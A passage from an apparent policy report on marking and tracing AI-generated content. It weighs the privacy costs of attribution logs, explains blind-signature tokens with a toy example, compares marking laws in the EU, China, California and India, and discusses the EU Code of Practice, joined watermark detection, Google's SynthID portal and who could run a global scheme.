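The hard cases are those that can't be resolved without naming a person, because the record that identifies the harasser would also identify the nurse. Xerox reportedly traced money but not pamphlets, which is a sensible way to separate such cases. The weakness of this practice was that outsiders had to trust the company to follow it.

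### Ways to limit the cost

WITNESS proposes requiring companies to keep a record of which tools and models made a file, and in what order, but to leave out anything that leads to an individual unless that person, or whoever controls the data, chose to include it. This would require more attribution than the final Code, which only encourages companies to name the system. The proposal would protect the nurse, but the threatened woman would learn only which chatbot wrote the threats. It would also protect users of rare tools less well, because if only one ward used an app, the app's name would point to a handful of people.

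People who want credit for their work could add their identity separately. The draft Code let authors include details such as an organisation's name or a copyright notice. This suits a photographer or a newspaper but doesn't help an investigator, because a person who sends threats won't volunteer a name. Adding a name could also become less voluntary if readers or platforms began to distrust files without a named author.

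Short retention limits what anyone can steal, demand or misuse. Google's 24-hour period seems reasonable for a detector, which needs little information after it gives its answer. It is harder to decide how long providers should keep their logs. If Heron's company deleted its logs after 30 days, managers who found the leaflet in the second month could not trace it, and neither could a victim who took two months to go to the police.

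A company could also keep the link to a person but release it only under a court order. This would address EFF's complaint that the government could identify a printer's buyer without involving a judge or notifying the person. But waiting for an order slows urgent cases, and the protection depends on the courts. Where judges follow the government's wishes, a dissident would be safer if the log did not exist.

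Flores recommends that users download the whole register instead of looking up single entries, so that nobody can see which entry they wanted. At one kilobyte per service, a file covering the 1,245 services on China's list would be about 1.2 megabytes, smaller than many photographs. The downloaded copy can go out of date, so a company removed from the register will look legitimate until the user's next download. Flores's design also needs a lookup under the company's own domain name, and he suggests using encrypted connections and reusing saved answers for this step.

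Anonymous credentials go further by letting people prove that they are allowed to use a service without revealing which customer they are. One method is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum published in the early 1980s. To illustrate, suppose Heron's company uses the toy keys from the earlier signing example, publishing 33 and 3 and keeping 7 secret.

1. The nurse's software chooses a token, 4, and a secret number, 2. It cubes the 2, multiplies the result by 4, and sends the company only the answer, 32.
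2. The company checks that her account has paid, then signs the 32 by raising it to the power of 7 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 32 again.
3. Her software divides this by its secret 2 and gets 16, which is a valid signature for 4, because 16 cubed leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33.

The nurse can now send her request without logging in, attaching the 4 and the 16. The company can tell that it signed the token for some paying customer, and it records the token as spent so nobody can use it twice. But it saw only the number 32 alongside her account, so it can't connect her to the leaflet. Her internet address or something she wrote in the request could still identify her.

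If the company used such tokens for its chatbot, it could not identify or ban a customer who wrote threats, and it would have nothing to hand over under a court order. That is a serious drawback for a service that can do great harm, but a much smaller one for a detector, whose operator mostly needs to stop people from running too many checks. Google could give each account a fixed number of tokens a day and enforce its limit without knowing who had uploaded which file.

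## What do laws require, and how could detectors be joined across companies and countries?

The European Union only requires AI companies to show that an output came from AI. California also requires the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique number, while China and India require some of these details. None of the four requires a mark to name the user. More than a hundred organisations have signed the EU's Code of Practice, agreeing to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Until they do, someone with a picture of unknown origin may have to try one company's detector after another.

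### What a mark has to contain

The EU column in this table combines the AI Act with the Code, which companies may choose not to sign.

| | EU | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That AI was used | Required | Required | Follows from the other details | Required |
| Provider | Encouraged | Name or code | Name | Through the unique number |
| System | Encouraged | Not required | Name | Through the unique number |
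| Version | Optional | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Time | Timestamp in signed files | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Unique number | Not required | For each piece of content | For each piece of content | For the tool used |
| Does it cover text? | Yes, from 200 tokens | Yes | No | No |

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. When a service creates a file, it has to store metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a number for that piece of content. Content that could mislead people also needs a label they can see or hear.

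Chinese platforms must look for this metadata and tell readers how strong the evidence is. A platform labels a picture as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as synthetic, "possibly" AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, and "suspected" if the platform has found only other signs of AI. The platform also adds its own name or code to the metadata, so an investigator could learn both which service made a picture and which platform spread it. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The measures leave penalties to existing laws.

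California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the date the EU's marking rules began to apply. Providers can put the required details in the file or link to a permanent web page that holds them. A watermark with room for only a short code might therefore satisfy the law if the code led to the right page, which would work much like a registry entry.

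The amendment also imposes duties on companies that don't make the content. From January 2027, large platforms must check files for origin data, show it to users when they find it, and not knowingly remove it. Sites that host model weights may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required marks. The rule for hosting sites could be hard to apply, because anyone who downloads an open-weight image model can switch off the software that adds its mark. A provider that breaks the law faces a penalty of $5,000 per day for each violation, so a violation lasting 30 days would cost $150,000.

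India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. A service that lets people create synthetic pictures, video or audio must label the results prominently. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the computer system that produced them. The wording leaves some doubt about whether every file needs its own identifier. Large social networks must ask uploaders to declare synthetic content and use technical tools to check their answers. A service that ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post, which could cost a large platform far more than California's penalties.

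A company that sells one image generator in all four places could use California's list everywhere and add India's permanent label. A C2PA manifest can hold every detail on the list. The credential in OpenAI's developer guide names the model as "gpt-image" without a version number, so it would probably need to include more detail or link to it.

The unique number is the most useful of these details to an investigator, who can use it to find the account behind an output if the provider keeps suitable logs. For the same reason, it is the most dangerous detail for someone like the nurse with the leaflet. California reduces the risk by forbidding providers' public detectors from displaying personal information. The EU's final Code does not require a unique number.

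### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make sure people can detect the mark. Companies outside Europe must also comply if people in the EU use the output, according to the account of the draft guidelines in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

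The duty began on 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* states that providers don't have to mark content that was available before August. Several years' worth of unmarked AI pictures will therefore stay in circulation, even if companies follow the law from now on.

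Under Chapter XII of the Act, a company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion would be €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so the maximum for a start-up with a turnover of €1 million would be €30,000.

The duty does not cover some outputs, including source code and short sequences of numbers or letters, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. If Claude's watermark did damage programs, as some have complained it would, European law would apparently allow Anthropic to leave code unmarked. The draft guidelines also generally excluded ordinary editing, such as spelling and grammar corrections.

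Deployers must also disclose deepfakes and AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The travel magazine wouldn't have to label its insulin paragraph, because an editor reviewed it and the magazine takes responsibility for publishing it. Even a required label doesn't identify the source. The EU's optional icon shows the letters "AI", and a publisher can add whether the content was generated or modified.

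### What signatories of the Code agree to do

Six independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, governments and other groups, according to the European Commission. It was published on 10 June 2026, and the Commission and a board of EU member states later judged it adequate. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 50. Those that don't must show compliance another way, which may mean comparing their own methods with the Code's, and can expect more questions from regulators.

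The European Commission's Code requires pictures, audio, video and documents to carry both signed metadata and a watermark. The drafters found that no single marking method yet met the Act's requirement that marks be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata.

Text in a chat window or on a web page can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens long. That is roughly 150 words, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The same text can need different marks depending on where it appears.

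| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| An 80-word paragraph in a chat | No | No |
| The same paragraph exported as a PDF | Yes | No |
| A 600-word article in a chat | No | Yes |
| The same article exported as a PDF | Yes | Yes |
| A picture | Yes | Yes |

The 150-word threshold makes technical sense because a short passage contains little evidence. But many scam messages and social media posts are shorter than that, so much of the text that people most want to trace doesn't need a mark. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as watermarks improve.

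Logging and content fingerprints are optional, and neither is enough on its own. A company that uses them may record only outputs for this purpose, and must give users control over what it records and for how long. These rules protect the nurse, but a person who writes threats could presumably use the same controls.

Signatories must offer a free detector for their own marks. Services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who run unusually many checks, but must give police, newsrooms, researchers and several other groups unlimited free access. Until text watermark detectors become more reliable, companies may restrict them to verified experts, as Anthropic does.

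Two less prominent rules would help people who dispute a result. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the file and the time of the check. An accused writer could then prove which file the detector examined and what result it gave. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one recognises old marks. If the company closes without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the authorities.

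The Code is weaker on accuracy. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates, but the Code sets no maximum, and companies can use their own tests until regulators recognise common ones. Two signatories could both comply even if one wrongly flagged ten times as many files as the other.

### One picture, four routes

Suppose a local newspaper receives a picture of a flooded hospital and doesn't know where it came from. The hypothetical Heron Image generated it, but someone took a screenshot, which removed the manifest and left only Heron's secret-key watermark. IPTC points out that fact-checkers currently have to upload such a picture to each AI company's system separately.

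Signatories must choose at least one of four ways to make this easier by 2 February 2027.

With a common query interface, the newspaper's software sends the picture to every company's detector in the same format and gets comparable answers. If 50 companies take part, Heron's detector reports a match and the other 49 should report none. This requires little change to existing watermarks, but up to 50 companies receive the newspaper's picture. And if each detector has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 5% of unmarked pictures would match at least one company.

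Heron's company adds a second mark, a **signpost** that anyone can read, containing perhaps just the number 17. The newspaper's software looks up 17 in a public list, finds Heron's detector and sends the picture only there. This makes false alarms much rarer. If the software mistakenly detected a signpost in 1% of unmarked pictures, and the detector wrongly confirmed 0.1% of those, only one unmarked picture in 100,000 would get a false match.

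Because the signpost is public, it's easier to imitate than Heron's watermark. Someone who added the number 17 to a real photograph would send the newspaper to Heron's detector, which should find nothing. Replacing Heron's 17 with another company's number would do more harm, because the newspaper would ask the wrong company and might stop looking. Software should therefore try other detectors when the one indicated by the signpost finds nothing.

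With a **shared detector**, several companies run one service. The newspaper uploads the picture once, and the service checks it for every member's mark. Membership must be open to any signatory, including small companies. This is the easiest option for the newspaper, but the companies have to trust the service with detectors, and perhaps keys, that could help someone forge their marks.

The Code leaves open the option of an equivalent solution, provided that the result is comparable. Companies might agree on one watermark that anyone's software could read without a secret. The newspaper could then check the picture on its own computer, although public detection would make the mark easier to forge or remove.

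The signpost is probably the best first step, with the common interface as a fallback. The Code already favours this order, since it requires companies that use the interface to avoid sending queries when they could read a signpost instead. An earlier draft made a publicly readable mark compulsory for pictures, audio and video, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Making the mark optional gives companies more freedom but weakens the scheme. If Heron's company chose a signpost, a second company the interface and a third a shared detector, all three could comply, but the newspaper would still need software that handled all three methods.

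There has been little progress so far beyond signed metadata, which already has a common standard. When the Code appeared in June, suitable standards for joining watermark detectors did not yet exist. The Commission planned to launch two task forces in September, partly to advance the technology, but by mid-November its page on the Code listed no results from them. No large signatory appears to have announced a signpost or a common interface for general use.

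The Code also encourages companies to list their detectors in public registries, if someone creates them. Such a registry would be much smaller than a registry of models, because it would need only each company's name, its signpost number, and the address of its detector. The newspaper could use it to trace an unknown picture to the right company.

### Google's portal

The closest thing to a shared detector is Google's SynthID portal, which recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Simons points out that before the portal opened to the public in October 2026, Gemini could detect only Google's SynthID marks and OpenAI's site could detect only OpenAI's.

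The portal accepts 20 file formats but not text, according to Rijo. It can apparently name a provider, since Google's sample result says a video of a raccoon "was made or edited with Google AI". However, the general explanation of a positive result mentions only a model that uses SynthID. Neither the sample nor the explanation gives a model version.

*Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio by October. In May the figures were about 100 billion and 60,000 years. Google was therefore marking roughly 570 million images and videos a day over the summer. People made just over a million checks a day through Search, Gemini and Chrome, or about one for every 570 newly marked items. Almost all marked files probably go unchecked unless platforms check them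 automatically, and the detector portal's terms forbid bulk checks by software.

Users must sign in to the portal with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. When Simons asked, Google's representative confirmed that there was no other way to sign in. The portal's daily limits also seem to conflict with the Code, under which newsrooms and researchers should have unlimited access. If Google relies on the portal to comply, it will need a separate arrangement for them.

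The newspaper with the flooded hospital picture benefits because one upload covers four companies, including two of the largest makers of AI pictures. A small developer could also join an established scheme instead of building its own watermark and detector.

When several companies use Google's SynthID, their marks all depend on one company's technology. A weakness in SynthID could affect them all at once, and Google's competitors have to accept that Google handles checks of their products' output. People can also test OpenAI's pictures with OpenAI's own checker, but a fault in the underlying watermark could mislead both checkers. As a signatory of the Code, Google has agreed to keep its own old marks detectable, but Nvidia and Kakao haven't signed and so have made no such promise under it.

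Keeping detectors separate also has drawbacks. Meta runs its own checker for pictures from its Muse Image models, and Constantin mentions a Reuters test in July in which the checker missed Meta's own pictures after they were cropped. A well-funded shared detector may work better than many separate ones.

On balance, the portal is worth using now, but it would be a poor basis for a compulsory worldwide scheme unless outsiders could test it at scale and another organisation could take it over. Google could also let several independent bodies run the detector, so that no single company decided who could check a picture.

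### Who has signed, and who hasn't

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labels, with 56 signing both.

The signatories of the marking section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are less expected, such as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council. Companies that specialise in marking and detection can also sign, so the total of 103 signatures is not a count of generators.

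Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, Adobe, Midjourney and xAI, which makes Grok, are missing from the list. So are DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, so none of the largest Chinese developers has joined. A company that isn't on the list may still mark its output. Nvidia uses SynthID, and Adobe helped found C2PA. The law applies to these companies' services in the EU whether or not they sign.

Not signing mainly affects joined detection, because a company that hasn't signed never agreed to the February deadline. Article 50 still requires marks to be interoperable as far as is technically feasible, so regulators could press these companies to take part. But they would have to argue each case, and a company could reasonably reply that the standards don't exist yet.

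A missing signature matters less when another company in the chain has signed. For example, Amazon hosts the model that wrote the insulin paragraph, but Anthropic, which has signed, adds the watermark.

### Who could run a wider scheme?

A worldwide scheme would need someone to decide who may join, to pay the bills and to deal with companies that break the rules. Four kinds of organisation could plausibly do this.

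| | Who admits and checks companies | Who pays | What happens to a rule-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | National authorities, which the treaty body inspects | Member states | Its own government has to act |
| National registers that recognise one another | Each country's regulator | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The regulator can fine it or restrict its sales |
| Industry consortium | The consortium, or assessors it chooses | Member companies | The consortium removes it from the list |
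| Standards body that assigns codes | An office that confirms who the applicant is | Applicants, through fees | The office can mark its code inactive |

A treaty body would have the strongest claim to speak for every country. A useful precedent is the directory, run by the UN's aviation agency, of the keys that countries use to sign electronic passports. Both the United States and China take part, and each country benefits because its citizens' passports become easier to check abroad. A government has less to gain from helping foreigners trace pictures made with its companies' AI, and may have a reason to prevent it if its own agencies use AI for propaganda. Negotiations could also take years, and a watermark standard written into a treaty might be obsolete before the treaty took effect.

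National registers could build on existing systems. China already numbers its public AI services, and its labelling measures require each AI-generated file to carry the provider's name or code. A European checker could match that code to a register entry without China changing its system. However, a careless or dishonest register could list a false key for a well-known company, a risk that browsers also face with certificate authorities. Countries could limit the damage by accepting each register's entries only for companies based in its territory. They would still have to decide how to treat a register they distrusted, since ignoring it would leave a large gap in coverage if that country was home to a major developer.

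An industry consortium can move fastest. C2PA has built a trust list and a conformance programme without waiting for a treaty, and Google added three partners to its detector through private agreements. But expulsion is a serious penalty only if customers or platforms insist on membership, as browsers do with website certificates. A consortium run mainly by American companies would also struggle to gain acceptance in China, and one that included most large developers might be accused of shutting out competitors.

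A standards body would have the smallest job. It would give Heron's company a number, as SAE does for carmakers, and publish where to find the company's detector and keys. It would not judge whether the model was safe or its marks were accurate, so rival states would have less to argue about. It would also be cheap. If 5,000 providers each paid €200 a year, the body would have €1 million, probably enough for a small staff and a well-protected database. But dishonest companies could get numbers as easily as honest ones, and the body would have little power over any of them.

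Small developers would do best under a scheme that let them rely on others. The Code already lets an app maker use the watermark and detector of the company that supplies its model. About half of the organisations that signed by July were small or recent companies, which suggests that the burden isn't prohibitive, though some of them may have little to mark. An inspection by a treaty body, or a long conformance review, would be much harder for a two-person company than for Google. Very small providers could share an identifying code, as small carmakers do.

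None of the four could make everyone join. Regulators can act against an unlisted company that sells a public service in their country, and app stores or platforms could refuse to carry the service. Both can do little about someone who runs an open-weight model at home. A scheme should therefore report an unmarked picture as having no known source, and never as human-made or as the work of an unregistered company.

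It is probably best to divide the work. A standards body could assign the numbers, companies could run detectors alone or together, and national regulators could test those detectors and punish false marking. Countries could begin without a treaty and add one later if their registers kept conflicting. The numbers would have to be permanent. If Heron's company closed and the standards body gave 17 to another company, the picture of the flooded hospital would then appear to come from that company.
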